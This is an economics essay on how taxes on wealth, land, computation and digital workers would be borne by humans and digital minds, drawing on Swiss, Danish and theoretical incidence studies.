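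Saving therefore accounts for at most 11 of the 187 points. A government that covered the whole world and received reports from every bank and share register would not face most of the rest. Moves between cantons would cancel out, hiding assets would be harder, and a rise in house prices does not increase the number of houses. This is the best evidence that human wealth is inelastic once a government can see it. The elasticity therefore also depends partly on how much the government spends on finding assets.

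However, six years is a short time to observe saving. Denmark provides evidence over a longer period, and its records are better because banks and other institutions reported most assets directly. In 1989 it cut its wealth tax from 2.2% to 1% and doubled the exemption for married couples. Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation*, compared couples whom the new exemption freed from the tax with single people of similar wealth and with couples in other wealth brackets. Eight years later, the freed couples had about 19% more taxable wealth than they would otherwise have had. For the very rich, the increase was 31%, measured against people who gained nothing from the cut because a ceiling already limited their total tax bill. Between a tenth and a fifth of these increases was tax that the owners no longer paid. The tax records cannot show how much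 of the rest was extra saving and how much was better reporting.

### The first year and the thirtieth

Most of the wealthy Danes were over 50, and they were still accumulating. People who reached the richest 1% were on average still in the richest 2% at age 90. Jakobsen and colleagues fitted this pattern with a model in which the rich care a good deal about the wealth they leave at death, then used it to project the effects of the tax cut. After thirty years, the projected effects grew to 30% for the moderately wealthy and 65% for the very wealthy. The corresponding long-run elasticities are 0.77 and 1.15.

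In the two-base example, rates of 18% on humans and 2% on digital minds do more harm than equal rates if the human elasticity is above about 0.77. The elasticity for moderately wealthy Danes is about at that threshold, and for the very wealthy it is well above it. At an elasticity of 1.15, the total loss would be 1.90, against 1.48 under equal rates. The best rates would then be about 12% on humans and 8% on digital minds, so humans would still be taxed more, but by a much smaller margin.

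Wealth can be hard to tax efficiently even when few people emigrate. In their study of migration in Scandinavia, Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that for each extra dollar of wealth tax, the government loses 22 cents because people leave and 54 cents because those who stay save less, invest differently, or avoid or evade the tax. Preventing all emigration would therefore recover less than a third of the lost revenue.

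Fast-thinking legislators might reply that thirty years is too far away to matter. If they thought a thousand times faster than humans, thirty years would feel like thirty thousand, and an economy that doubled every month would double 360 times in that time. They could reasonably care more about the first-year response.

But savings would also respond faster in such an economy. The Danish effect took decades to build up because returns were a few per cent a year. If an investment returned 100% a month, an owner who reinvested 90% of the return instead of 95% would be 27% poorer after a year. Births and house-building would not speed up in this way, so a human's shareholdings could adjust fully within months while the human population still took a lifetime.

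### Necessities and a tax on existence

Humans need food, heating and medicine, and buy nearly as much of them when prices rise. They can switch to cheaper food within days, grow vegetables or wear a coat indoors, but they soon reach the minimum they need. However, this tax base is small. Suppose a rentier receives 100,000 a year and spends 5,000 on necessities. A 20% tax on necessities would raise at most 1,000 from the rentier, and raising 20,000 would need a rate of 400%. If someone with an income of 6,000 also spent 5,000 on necessities, the 20% tax would take a sixth of their income.

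A tax on being a living human has no such limit and causes hardly any short-run response. An adult can escape it only by dying, emigrating or ceasing to be biological, though prospective parents can also have fewer children. Nobody knows how births would respond to such a tax. If it cut them by 10% and people lived for 80 years, the population would be about 0.1% smaller after one year, 4% smaller after thirty and 10% smaller after eighty. These figures leave out the further drop in births from having fewer parents.

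Becoming digital would be a much faster way out, and in Hanson's scenario the technology exists from the start. People who expected to survive the scan as an emulation might leave the tax base in a day, but those who thought the emulation would be a different person would see scanning as suicide. As the first group left, the remaining people would be less responsive to the tax on average, so the inverse-elasticity rule would imply a higher rate on them.

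### What digital minds can change

Nobody has measured how digital minds respond to tax. These are rough judgements about how each base could shrink:

| What the government taxes | How to escape | Time needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Run one mind at double speed instead of two | Minutes | Less variety of skills |
| Running speed | Run more copies, each more slowly | Minutes | Each task takes longer |
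| Location | Send the mind's file to machines abroad | Hours, if machines are free | Rent abroad and slower contact with customers |
| Legal form | Become a company, or the property of one | Days to months | Legal fees and perhaps lost rights |
| Hardware | Stop replacing old machines, or build elsewhere | Years | Stranded sites and power lines |

The first two escapes offset each other. If running a mind twice as fast takes twice the hardware, a tax on copies encourages fewer, faster minds, and a tax on speed encourages more, slower ones. Total computation need not change in either case. A tax on computation itself would cover both number and speed, leaving no reason to trade one for the other. Digital minds therefore look much more elastic when the government taxes each copy than when it taxes the computation they use.

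A single digital mind can move abroad in an afternoon, but a mass move is limited by the spare hardware elsewhere. If a country has 100 units of hardware and the rest of the world has 5 units to spare, at most 5% of the country's computation can leave in the first week. The remaining minds must wait for new server halls, outbid others for existing ones, or share the spare machines and think more slowly. Humans face a similar bottleneck with housing, though a server hall probably takes less time to build than a city.

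A digital mind could change its legal form without any change in hardware. Multinational companies already shift ownership of intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, and the file that stores a digital mind could be such an asset. A mind taxed as a worker might arrange for a company to own it and record its wages as maintenance costs, but it would then risk the company refusing to pay them.

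Hardware is hard to hide, and once it is in place, its supply responds slowly to tax. If a server earns 100 a month and its electricity costs 40, the owner will keep it running under any tax below 60. When it wears out, the owner will buy another only if the after-tax income covers the price. The elasticity may therefore be close to zero in the first year and high after a few years, as servers need replacing. Owners could ship some machines abroad sooner, but the sites and power lines would stay. In that first year, a legislature looking for an inelastic base might do better to tax its own citizens' servers than human shareholdings, which people can sell or conceal much faster.

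### Metering computation

A tax on computation requires a way to measure it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that this is feasible for today's AI systems. They propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that providers already count for billing. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the AI company pays ten cents to the government of the country where the customer uses them. The company would owe the same tax if it moved the model to a data centre in a tax haven.

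An AI company could still cheat, for example by splitting the same text into fewer tokens or not counting reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues would require firms that rent out computing power to keep independent records, since large cloud companies already log how much computation each client uses and of what type. An auditor would first compare the reported tokens with those records. If that failed, the company would pay a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved technical problems, so for now only the last and most intrusive would work.

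Their paper makes a case for research and does not measure how much the tax base would shrink. It also covers only an economy in which humans are still the main consumers, and sets aside one in which AI systems consume as well as produce. That matters because a country can keep collecting the tax only if the customer stays there. A human customer in Athens is easy to locate, but a digital customer could move to another country's servers and buy there. The proposal also exempts purchases by businesses, so a digital mind whose employer paid for its running time might owe nothing.

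For digital minds, the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic in a computer, might be a better unit to tax than the token. A mind that thinks without selling text produces no tokens to bill, but it still uses arithmetic. Irwin and colleagues agree that such a tax may be easier to audit, but object that if engineers find a way to do the same work with half the operations, the tax halves too. The tax base would then shrink as efficiency improved, though gradually, and the improvements would save real resources.

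The largest gap is computation that people or companies run on their own machines, with no cloud firm to keep records. Owners would declare it themselves, as they do wealth in Switzerland. Irwin and colleagues suggest closing the gap with international registers of advanced chips and with on-chip devices that record their use. Hardware also draws so much power that an electricity meter would reveal a large server hall even if its owner had registered nothing. A share portfolio can't be detected this way, so on this point the digital base may be easier to tax than the wealth of humans who never move away.

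## Land taxes and who bears them

A government can tax land without meters or bank reports, because every plot has a fixed location and the government can collect from whoever claims to own it. Economists have recommended taxing land for two centuries, largely because the tax does not reduce the amount of land.

### Why a tax on bare land wastes so little

A landlord in a free market already charges the most that any tenant will pay. If the government takes 80% of the rent in tax, tenants will not offer more, and the landlord owes the tax even if the plot is empty. The landlord therefore keeps letting the plot at the old rent and pays the tax out of it. Skouras (1980), in *Land and Its Taxation as Issues in Economic Theory*, quotes the classical economist David Ricardo, who held that a tax on rent falls wholly on landlords. Ricardo expected other taxes on farming to raise food prices and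 fall mostly on consumers. For example, a farmer can avoid a tax on each cultivated acre by leaving poor fields unploughed. To fall wholly on landlords, a tax must therefore depend on what a site could earn, whether or not anyone uses it.

The American writer Henry George turned this into a political programme in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), which called for replacing all other taxes with a single tax on land. His followers add a moral argument. The usual rationale, as Goodwin-Hawkins (2026) describes it in *A Land Value Tax for Wales?*, is that land value comes largely from the surrounding society and economy and only slightly from the owner's efforts. Digital legislators might find this persuasive. If millions of digital minds crowd into a city, they raise the value of every site in it, including sites that humans have owned for generations and done nothing to improve.

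A land tax can still cause some deadweight loss. Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024) note in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation* that land reclamation in the Netherlands and Denmark suggests supply is not perfectly fixed in the long run. A bigger problem is separating the value of land from the value of improvements to it. If a farmer spends 1,000 on drains that add 80 a year to a field's rent, she earns 8% a year. If assessors count that added rent as land rent, an 80% tax leaves her 16 a year, or 1.6%, and she won't dig the drains.

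Assessors can also make large mistakes. If a house and its plot sell for 300 and the house would cost 240 to rebuild, the land is worth 60. A 10% error in the building cost is 24, which makes the land value wrong by 40%. Neidle (2026), in *What Would a Land Value Tax Actually Do?*, modelled a British land tax with detailed modern data, and the land valuations were still fragile. Denmark froze its land assessments from 2011 into the 2020s while it developed a new valuation system. According to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Housing Taxation Agreement Stabilises House Prices* (2017), that system would give some homes, including many flats, much higher valuations. A revaluation can therefore raise an owner's tax even if the rate stays the same.

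This difficulty might work against humans. Bare fields sell often enough for assessors to compare prices, but a site in an em city would rarely sell without the server tower on it. Assessors could therefore value human farmland more confidently, and with less risk of dispute, than the far more expensive land under the towers.

Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues, in *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus*, put land at more than half of all non-financial assets in the United States. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, expect land's share of income to grow if machines replace human labour. They argue that when machine workers can be produced, growth depends on resources that cannot be, such as land, their main example, and the owners of those resources collect the gains. Humans who owned well-placed sites could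 then grow very rich without doing anything.

### When land rent can pay for a city

In 1979 the economists Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, a city's total land rent equals its spending on local public goods, and so could pay for all of it, if the city has the population that makes each resident best off. Economists call this the Henry George theorem. It assumes identical residents and services that cost the same however many people use them. In their model, residents commute to the centre, and total land rent includes only the part of each site's rent that exceeds the rent at the city's edge.

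A simpler model without commuting gives the same result. N residents produce an output F(N) on a fixed area of land. Each earns a wage equal to the output that one more resident would add, F′(N), and landowners receive the rest:

land rent = F(N) − N × F′(N)

If public services cost G, each resident can consume (F(N) − G)/N. Each additional resident shares the cost of the services but also crowds the land. Consumption per head is highest when a newcomer adds as much output as the average resident consumes, so F′(N) = (F(N) − G)/N. Rearranging gives F(N) − N × F′(N) = G, and the left-hand side is the land rent.

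For instance, suppose output is 20 times the square root of the population and services cost 100. The best population is 100. Output is then 200, of which workers receive 100 and landowners receive 100 in rent, so taxing all the rent pays for the services. With 64 residents the rent would be 80, which is too little, and with 144 it would be 120, which would leave a surplus.

Em cities might well grow past the size that maximizes consumption per head, because nobody who copies ems for profit is aiming for that size. Land rents would then more than cover the cost of city services. But the theorem compares a city's rents with that city's own spending, so it supports taxing sites in em cities, whoever owns them, to pay for those cities, but not taxing a human farm 500 miles away that gets nothing from the spending.

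### What happens to the price

A plot of land earns 5 a year in rent, and investors want a return of 5%, so it sells for 100. The government then announces a permanent tax of 80% of the rent. The owner will keep only 1 a year, and buyers who still want 5% will pay no more than 20. Whoever owns the plot on the day of the announcement loses 80. Someone who buys it the next day for 20 earns 1 a year after tax, the same 5% as on any other investment. The buyer pays the government 4 every year but loses nothing, because the lower purchase price makes up for the tax.

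Denmark taxes the assessed value of land rather than its rent. If assessments follow market prices, the price becomes

rent ÷ (discount rate + tax rate)

To take 80% of the rent in the example, the government would need an annual tax of 20% of the plot's value. The price would again be 20, and 20% of that is 4.

News of the tax can also arrive in stages. If investors think the tax has a one-in-four chance of passing, the price drops to 80 before any vote. An owner who sells then loses 20, and the buyer loses another 60 if the tax passes. This would favour fast thinkers, because digital traders who heard a rumour could sell shares in land companies to humans who had not heard it yet, although selling a field would take longer.

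A land tax that doesn't single out any group therefore falls on whoever owns land when the government announces the tax. The table shows the result for land worth 1,000 in total, with the same 80% tax and the same populations of ten billion humans and a trillion digital minds.

| Human share of land by value | Humans lose | Digital minds lose | Average loss per human, as a multiple of that per digital mind |
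|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 560 | 240 | About 230 |
| 10% | 80 | 720 | About 11 |

The tax raises 40 a year in either case, but if humans hold 10%, the digital majority is voting mainly to tax itself. The average human still loses more than the average digital mind, because humans own more land per head. The shares are of land value, not area, so if ems are packed into a few expensive cities, as Hanson pictures, humans could own most of the Earth's surface and still have a share closer to 10%.

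Later tax records could be misleading about who bore the tax. If humans held 70% of the land when news of the tax broke and then sold it all to digital minds, the digital minds would make every payment from then on. Humans would still have borne 70% of the loss, because they sold after the price fell.

Lenders can also bear part of the loss. If an owner has borrowed 50 against a plot worth 100 and its value falls to 20, she still owes 50. Where the law lets her settle the debt by handing over the plot, she loses 50 and the lender loses 30. If the lender is a bank with human shareholders, some of the burden falls on humans who have never owned land.

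### The Danish reform and the dispute about it

To measure capitalisation, economists need land taxes that change for reasons unrelated to house prices. This happened in Denmark in 2007, when the country merged most of its 270 municipalities, leaving 98. Merging municipalities that had different land tax rates had to adopt a single rate. Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou (2017), in *Land Taxes and Housing Prices*, studied 211,209 sales of single-family homes in 250 areas between 2001 and 2008. The tax rate rose in 139 areas, by an average of 0.34% of land value a year, and fell in 105, by an average of 0.26%.

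In 2003, before the government announced the reform, average prices in the two groups of areas were almost equal. By 2007, prices had grown 7 percentage points less where the tax rose. After allowing for differences between homes and areas, Høj and colleagues estimated that an extra land tax worth 0.1% of a home's value each year cut its price by about 4.3%. Buyers would pay that much less if they discounted all future payments of the extra tax at 2.3% a year. Since Danish households faced real interest rates of about 2 to 3%, they concluded that prices fully reflected the tax. The published version, *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (2018), reached the same conclusion.

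The estimate is not very precise, with a margin of error that covers discount rates from about 1.5% to 5%. The implied rate jumped to 4.1% in 2008, when new land assessments and the financial crisis both affected the market, and the study did not attribute that figure to the tax.

Nielsson and colleagues later studied the same reform and found no effect on prices. They used about a million sales between 1995 and 2019, comparing each home's price with its own earlier price and comparing neighbouring areas that had merged. They also used differences in how much of a home's value is land, since a land tax is larger relative to the price when that share is higher. At a 5% discount rate, an extra annual tax of 1% of a home's value should reduce its price by 20%. The main estimate was a 2.7% rise, and the margin of error excluded any fall of more than about 13%.

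Nielsson and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier one to holiday homes. Areas where the tax fell had more of these homes, and prices there began to follow a different trend around the time of the reform. When they put holiday homes back into their data and stopped adjusting for how common such homes were, they found a large price effect that implied a discount rate of about 2.4%. The effect disappeared when they excluded holiday homes and made the adjustment again. This is good evidence against the earlier result, but it doesn't settle the matter, because one of their tests, which used only the differences in tax changes between areas, could not exclude full capitalisation at discount rates above 4.4%.

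If the price did not fall, someone other than the original owner must be paying part of the tax. About half of Danish households rent, and nearly all private rents are controlled. The main types of control let landlords add a tax increase to the rent. A controlled rent can be lower than the tenant would be willing to pay, so the landlord can pass on the tax without losing the tenant. The landlord's income after tax then stays the same, and so does the price of the land. However, prices did not fall for single-family homes either, most of which are owner-occupied. Nielsson and colleagues suggest that the option of renting might influence those prices too, but they call this speculative.

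Buyers may also have overlooked the tax. That seems less likely for a digital buyer who can read the whole tax code before making an offer. I would therefore not treat the Danish result as a forecast for digital buyers in a free land market. In a society with rent controls, however, land taxes could well fall on tenants, human or digital.

The reform better supports the claim that land taxes waste little. Nielsson and colleagues found no effect on the amount of housing after nine years, and owners were no more likely to sell. Higher taxes also did not prompt people to build on empty plots, though some of George's followers had hoped they would. The share of homeowners over 60 fell by about 6% for each percentage point of tax, probably because older people chose to move to cheaper areas, an option they would not have under a worldwide tax.

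Taxes that include buildings work differently because owners can respond by building less. Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *Welfare Effects of Property Taxation*, studied 5,200 German municipal tax reforms and found that landlords passed higher property taxes on to renters in full. A legislature that taxed land and buildings together could therefore end up taxing tenants.

### Compensating owners and phasing the tax in

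If land prices fall by the full value of the tax, the people who own land when it is introduced bear the cost of all future payments. The government could compensate them, but full compensation would use up the revenue. To pay the plot's owner 80, it would have to borrow 80 at 5%, and the interest of 4 a year would equal the revenue from the tax. Paying half would leave the government 2 a year and the owner 40 poorer. The government could instead tax only future increases in rent, but owners would still lose if the price they paid had included expected increases.

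Høj and colleagues recommend changing land taxes gradually. This only partly reduces the owner's loss, because buyers anticipate the later increases. If the tax on the plot rose by 4 percentage points a year until it reached 80% after twenty years, the price would fall at once from 100 to about 48. The owner would lose 52 instead of the 80 lost under an immediate 80% tax, and the government would give up revenue worth the other 28.

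Hou, Kumhof and Shao (2026), in *The Potential and Utility of Land Value Taxation*, simulated gradually raising China's land tax from 3.72% to 13.72% over twenty years while cutting the consumption tax. Total output stayed roughly the same, whereas funding the same cut with income taxes reduced output by up to 8%. Slow change can thus preserve the efficiency gain, but total output does not measure what landowners lose.

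### Feldstein's challenge

The price example kept the interest rate at 5%. *The Surprising Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent* (Feldstein, 1977) argues that a tax on all land would lower it. In the paper's model, people save for retirement and can hold their savings as land or as produced capital, such as machines. When a tax makes land cheaper, savers spend less on land and put more into machines. The extra machines make workers and land more productive, so wages and pre-tax rents rise. The return on machines falls, and the interest rate falls with it, which makes any given future rent worth more today.

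A 20% tax on the rent from the plot that yields 5 would lower the plot's price from 100 to 80 if nothing else changed. If the extra machines raised the rent to 5.1 and cut the interest rate to 4.5%, the price would be about 91. Feldstein showed that the price could even end up higher than before the tax.

Landowners would then bear less of the tax, and people who live on the return from machines would bear more. In Hanson's society these may be the same people. A human who owned both land and shares would lose less on the land and more on the shares. The workers who gained from higher wages would be digital, and their gain might not last, since higher wages would encourage more copying.

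Critics replied that the result depends on how people save. In 1979 Guillermo Calvo, Laurence Kotlikoff and Carlos Rodriguez showed that landowners bear the whole burden if people also save for their heirs. A later paper, *The Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent in an Altruistic Overlapping Generations Economy*, argues that landowners need not bear it all even when people leave bequests. George Fane argued in 1984 that the shifting disappears in Feldstein's own setting if the government issues bonds to compensate landowners. Petrucci (2004), in *On the Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent with Infinite Horizons*, found no shifting when people live forever, if they too receive compensation.

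These assumptions about saving fit this society poorly, because digital minds need not age or retire, and the wealthy Danes in the previous section kept accumulating into old age, apparently with their heirs in mind. The economist Poutvaara points out that Feldstein's effect disappears in a small open economy, where domestic investment does not depend on how residents divide their savings. Feldstein's argument is therefore most relevant to a very large country or a world government.

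### When the owners need the money more

Korinek and Lockwood take account of how much landowners need their money in a model with two kinds of property: capital, which people can produce, and a fixed factor such as land, which they cannot. The government shares its revenue equally and counts everyone's welfare equally. A consumption tax already reaches landowners when they spend their rents. A rate of 37.5%, for example, has the same effect as taxing land rents and initial capital at about 27%. If the government cannot raise the consumption tax any further, it should set the tax on the fixed factor so that

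Cov(u′, f) = 0

Here f is the amount of land, the fixed factor, that a person owns, and u′ is the extra welfare that person would get from one more unit of spending, which is higher for the poor. The covariance is negative if people with more land tend to need money less. A slightly higher tax then takes more from those people and gives everyone an equal share of the revenue, so total welfare rises. The government should keep raising the tax until the covariance is zero. If the covariance is positive, the tax is already too high.

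In a simple example, ten humans and ninety digital minds share a land rent of 100. The humans receive 70, or 7 each, and have no other income. The digital minds receive the other 30, or about 0.33 each, and also earn a wage.

| Digital wage | Human income before tax | Digital income before tax | Best tax on land rent | Everyone's income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.33 | 70% | 2.8 |
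| 8 | 7 | 8.33 | A 20% subsidy | 8.2 |

In the first row humans are richer, and the best tax takes most of their rent. In the second row they own the same amount of land but are poorer than digital minds, and any land tax widens the gap. A 70% tax would leave each human with 2.8 and each digital mind with 8.8. Under the formula, the best policy is instead a subsidy to landowners, funded by an equal charge on everyone. Land is equally fixed in both rows, so its elasticity cannot explain why the best policy changes from a heavy tax to a subsidy.

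Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey (2022), in *Equity and Efficiency Effects of Land Value Taxation*, reach a similar conclusion for households that differ from one another. Efficiency alone would justify taxing the full value of land, but concern for distribution can justify taxing less.

Group averages can also mislead a legislature, because the formula applies to individuals. If one of the ten humans owned all 70 units of rent, the average human in the second row would still be poorer than the average digital mind. But the other nine would have nothing, and a land tax with equal payments would help them at the expense of the richest person. Land ownership is also uneven today. In Denmark in 2001, according to Nielsson and colleagues, the top three tenths of the income distribution owned nearly half of the land by value, while more than 60% of people in the bottom half owned no property.

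Governments may be unable to distinguish income from land from income from capital, for instance when a company owns both. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best single rate on the two together is then higher than the best rate on capital alone, because the part that falls on land redistributes money without discouraging saving. This assumes that landowners are better off than everyone else. If they were poorer, the land income in the tax base would be a reason for a lower rate.

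Korinek and Lockwood list other fixed factors besides land, including radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate, though they warn that a tax on known deposits could discourage the search for new ones. Digital minds or their companies might own much of this property. A legislature that wanted efficient revenue would have the same reason to tax a digital mind's orbital slot as a human's field.

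## Taxes on mobile digital minds, and how humans can end up paying them

Human landowners who face a heavy land tax might ask the legislature to tax digital workers instead, but that could leave the landowners worse off. If digital workers can leave the country, or if nobody runs them unless their wages cover the cost, employers have to pay more per worker to make up for the tax. Employers then have less left to pay for land, which its owners cannot move elsewhere.

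### Taxing workers who earn only what they cost to run

In Hanson's scenario, copying pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running a worker. Suppose this cost is 1. If take-home pay rises above 1, someone makes more copies, and if it falls below 1, some workers shut down or move abroad. Suppose also that the country's output is

L^0.8 × T^0.2

where L is the number of digital workers and T is the amount of land, fixed at 1. Employers sell this output at a world price that they cannot change. They take on workers until one more would add only as much output as it costs, and landowners receive the rest.

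One more worker adds 0.8/L^0.2 to output. Without a tax, a worker costs 1, so L is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.328. Multiplying L and the land rent by 1,000 gives 328 workers and a rent of 81.9. If the government then charges employers 0.25 per worker, take-home pay still has to be 1, so each worker costs 1.25 and L falls to 0.64 to the fifth power, about 0.107, or 107 workers.

| | No tax | Tax of 0.25 per worker | Same revenue from a tax on rent |
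|---|---|---|---|
| Digital workers | 328 | 107 | 328 |
| Take-home wage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 409.6 | 167.8 | 409.6 |
| Revenue | 0 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Rent left for landowners | 81.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |

The tax on workers raises 26.8 for the government but costs landowners 48.4, even though it isn't levied on them. The workers who remain take home as much as before. If the government took the 26.8 directly from rent, landowners would lose only 26.8, because no workers would leave. Human landowners should therefore prefer the tax on rent if the government is going to use one of the two. This holds even if humans own only part of the land. With 70% of it, they would lose 33.9 under the tax on workers and 18.8 under the tax on rent.

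The example is extreme, because 0.25 is the tax per worker that raises the most revenue. Doubling it to 0.5 would raise only 21.6. A tax of 0.05 would do much less damage for each unit raised. Landowners would lose 14.5 and the government would collect 12.8, so landowners would still bear the whole tax but lose only 1.7 beyond it. This extra loss also depends on how easily employers can do without workers. In the example, a 1% rise in the cost of a worker reduces employment by about 5%, because land receives only a fifth of output. If land received half, employment would fall by about 2%.

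### An eighteenth-century argument

HET Website's *Physiocratic Fiscal Doctrine* describes a much broader claim by the Physiocrats, a group of eighteenth-century French economists. They held that people pass every tax on to someone else until it reaches the "net product", the surplus that land yields above the cost of farming it. Landlords took this surplus as rent, so the Physiocrats concluded that a single tax on rent would be the most efficient way to raise the same money.

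Adam Smith also thought that taxes on wages would fall on rent. Ricardo too assumed that labourers could not pay, but he argued in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) that a tax on wages forces employers to raise wages and is therefore "wholly a tax on profits", to which landlords contribute nothing. Dome (1998), in *Adam Smith's theory of tax incidence*, explains that Smith took the rate of profit as given and let rent adjust, whereas Ricardo's system of prices leaves rent out, so profit has to adjust.

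In the example above, rent adjusts because employers must match what investors could earn elsewhere, which is a reasonable assumption for a small country. If a world government taxed all digital workers, investors could not avoid the tax by moving their money, and profits could fall as Ricardo expected, at least until people saved less. Whether the tax lowered rent or profits would matter a great deal to a human who owned only a farm, but it might matter little to a retired human who owned both land and shares, since the tax would reduce their income from one or the other.

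### When investors can leave

The economist Roger Gordon set out the modern version of the argument, which is about capital, in 1986, and others extended it. Suppose investors can earn 5% anywhere in the world, and a small country taxes profits earned within its borders at 20%. Investors will keep money there only if it earns 6.25% before tax, so they withdraw capital until what remains is scarce enough to earn that much. That leaves less equipment to use with labor and land, so wages and rents fall, while investors still receive 5% after tax. Workers and landowners would be better off paying the tax directly, because the capital would then stay.

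This reasoning applies to taxes based on where capital is used. A government can instead tax its residents on all their income, at home and abroad, so that they save no tax by investing elsewhere. Razin and Sadka (1989), in *International Tax Competition and Gains from Tax Harmonization*, compared the two approaches for a pair of small countries that compete with each other and trade with the rest of the world. If both can enforce taxes on their residents' foreign income, each does best by taxing all of its residents' capital income at one rate and not taxing foreign investors. If residents can escape tax by investing in the rest of the world, competition drives the tax on capital income to zero, and the whole burden falls on labour or land. The two countries gain nothing by sharing tax information, because investors can use a third country. Razin and Sadka suggested that this might explain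 why the European Community dropped its plan for a withholding tax on capital income.

Workers cannot move in that model, so they share the burden with landowners. In a digital society, workers could leave along with the capital and most humans would earn no wages, so land would be the main thing left to tax. Taxing digital citizens wherever they run could prevent this if citizenship is hard to give up. A human may need years to acquire a new citizenship, but a digital mind might avoid the tax by starting a copy abroad that had never been a citizen, handing its work to the copy and shutting itself down.

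Owners of mobile capital cannot always shift so much of a tax onto workers and landowners. *Who Bears the Burden of the Corporate Tax in The Open Economy?* models the United States and a larger economy representing the rest of the world, and assumes that American and foreign products are imperfect substitutes. In most versions of the model, owners of domestic capital bear most of a corporate tax in the long run, and workers and landowners bear little. One reason is that when investment leaves, the supply of distinctive American products falls, so their prices rise and the remaining capital earns more. A country whose digital workers provided something that foreign ones could not easily replace might therefore be able to tax the firms that employ them without hurting landowners much. If humans owned those firms, though, they would bear the tax as shareholders.

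### When digital workers pay the tax themselves

In the subsistence example, the supply of digital workers was unlimited at a take-home wage of 1. At the opposite extreme, there is a fixed number of workers, 328, who can live on less than 1 and cannot leave. Employers will not pay more than 1 for any of them, so a tax of 0.25 reduces take-home pay to 0.75. The government collects 81.9 and landowners lose nothing.

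Most cases would fall somewhere between these two. Let e be the percentage by which the number of workers falls when take-home pay falls by 1%. For a small tax in this economy, landowners' share of the burden is about

e/(e + 5)

The 5 is the percentage by which employers reduce hiring when a worker's cost rises by 1%.

| Response of digital workers (e) | Workers' share | Landowners' share |
|---|---|---|
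| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% |

Estimates of the mobility elasticity of today's highly paid foreign workers range from about 1 to 2. If digital workers were no more responsive than that, they would bear at least 70% of the tax, which is far from what the Physiocrats expected. The burden moves mainly onto land only if digital workers are more than twice as responsive as the most mobile workers today. Easy copying might make them so, but the ability to send a file abroad would not be enough. A mind with customers, friends and legal rights in one country might accept a pay cut to stay there.

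Restrictions on copying would have a similar effect. Suppose the law allowed only 107 digital workers. Each would earn 1.25 before tax but cost only 1 to run, so a tax of 0.25 would take the whole surplus without making anyone leave. Land rent would be 33.6 with or without the tax, because the limit on numbers would already have reduced it. The limit would hurt landowners as much as the earlier tax, but the workers would keep the combined surplus of 26.8 unless the government taxed it. A legislature that restricted copying for political reasons, as Bostrom and Shulman thought a democracy might have to, would therefore create an efficient tax base among its own voters.

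Wages could also stay above subsistence because some minds are better than others. If only one engineer's copies can do a job, and the engineer limits their number, part of their pay is economic rent. A tax on that rent need not drive them away, as long as other countries do not offer them more.

The burden may also change over time. Server owners, including any human shareholders, could bear much of the tax at first because the supply of hardware responds slowly to it. Landowners would lose more later, as the machines wore out.

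Human customers could also pay the tax. In the example, employers sold at a world price, so they could not charge more. Suppose instead that humans in one country buy medical advice from digital doctors, and the government taxes every sale to a customer living there. The doctors earn only enough to keep running, and they can sell to customers elsewhere. If the advice costs 1 without tax and the tax is 10%, humans will pay 1.10. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues proposed in 2026 would work this way if AI companies had no profit margin to absorb it. Taxing sales where the customer lives stops sellers from avoiding the tax by moving, but they can still pass it on to customers.

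### Separate rates or one rate for everyone

Governments that compete for digital minds have a reason to tax them less than humans. Each can offer newcomers a low rate while keeping a high rate on people and property that will not leave. If governments agreed to ban this, each would have to charge everyone the same rate but could still choose that rate. Economists disagree about whether this would raise or lower revenue.

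Janeba and Peters (1999), in *Tax Evasion, Tax Competition and the Gains from Nondiscrimination*, studied taxes on interest in Europe. They found that governments were in something like a prisoners' dilemma, in which each chose to give foreign savers special treatment and mobile savings escaped tax everywhere. Banning this special treatment would improve the outcome. In their model, one tax base is completely immobile and the other moves to whichever country taxes it less. Competition drives the tax on the mobile base to zero if countries can tax the two bases at separate rates. When each country must apply a single rate to both, a country with a large immobile base keeps its rate high and stops competing for the mobile one. The other country can then attract the mobile base with a lower rate that is still above zero.

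Keen (2001) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Preferential Regimes Can Make Tax Competition Less Harmful*. He argues that separate rates confine the fiercest competition to one part of the tax system, and that banning them lets it spread to the rest. In his model, two identical countries compete for two mobile bases, one more mobile than the other. The worldwide size of each base is fixed, so whatever one country loses the other gains. If the countries must charge a single rate, each is tempted to cut the rate on everything to attract the more mobile base.

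Wilson's *Tax Competition with and without Preferential Treatment of A Highly-Mobile Tax Base* considers identical countries, as in Keen's model, but assumes that one base is perfectly mobile and the other cannot move. If each country must tax both bases at the same rate, no pair of rates is stable. When both countries charge 40%, either can attract the whole mobile base by charging 39%. They undercut each other until one does better by giving up the mobile base and going back to 40%. Wilson modelled this by letting each government choose its rate at random, so that its rival cannot be sure of undercutting it. On average, revenue is the same as when countries set a separate rate for each base.

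The table gives a numerical example for each model. In each example, humans are the less mobile base and are taxed at 40% when separate rates are legal. The bases differ in size between rows, so the revenue figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Human rate under a single-rate rule | Revenue of both countries with separate rates | Revenue of both countries with a single rate |
|---|---|---|---|
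| Keen | 16% | 100 | 64 |
| Janeba and Peters | 40% in one country, 20% in the other | 48 | 54 |
| Wilson | About 28% on average | 80 | 80 on average |

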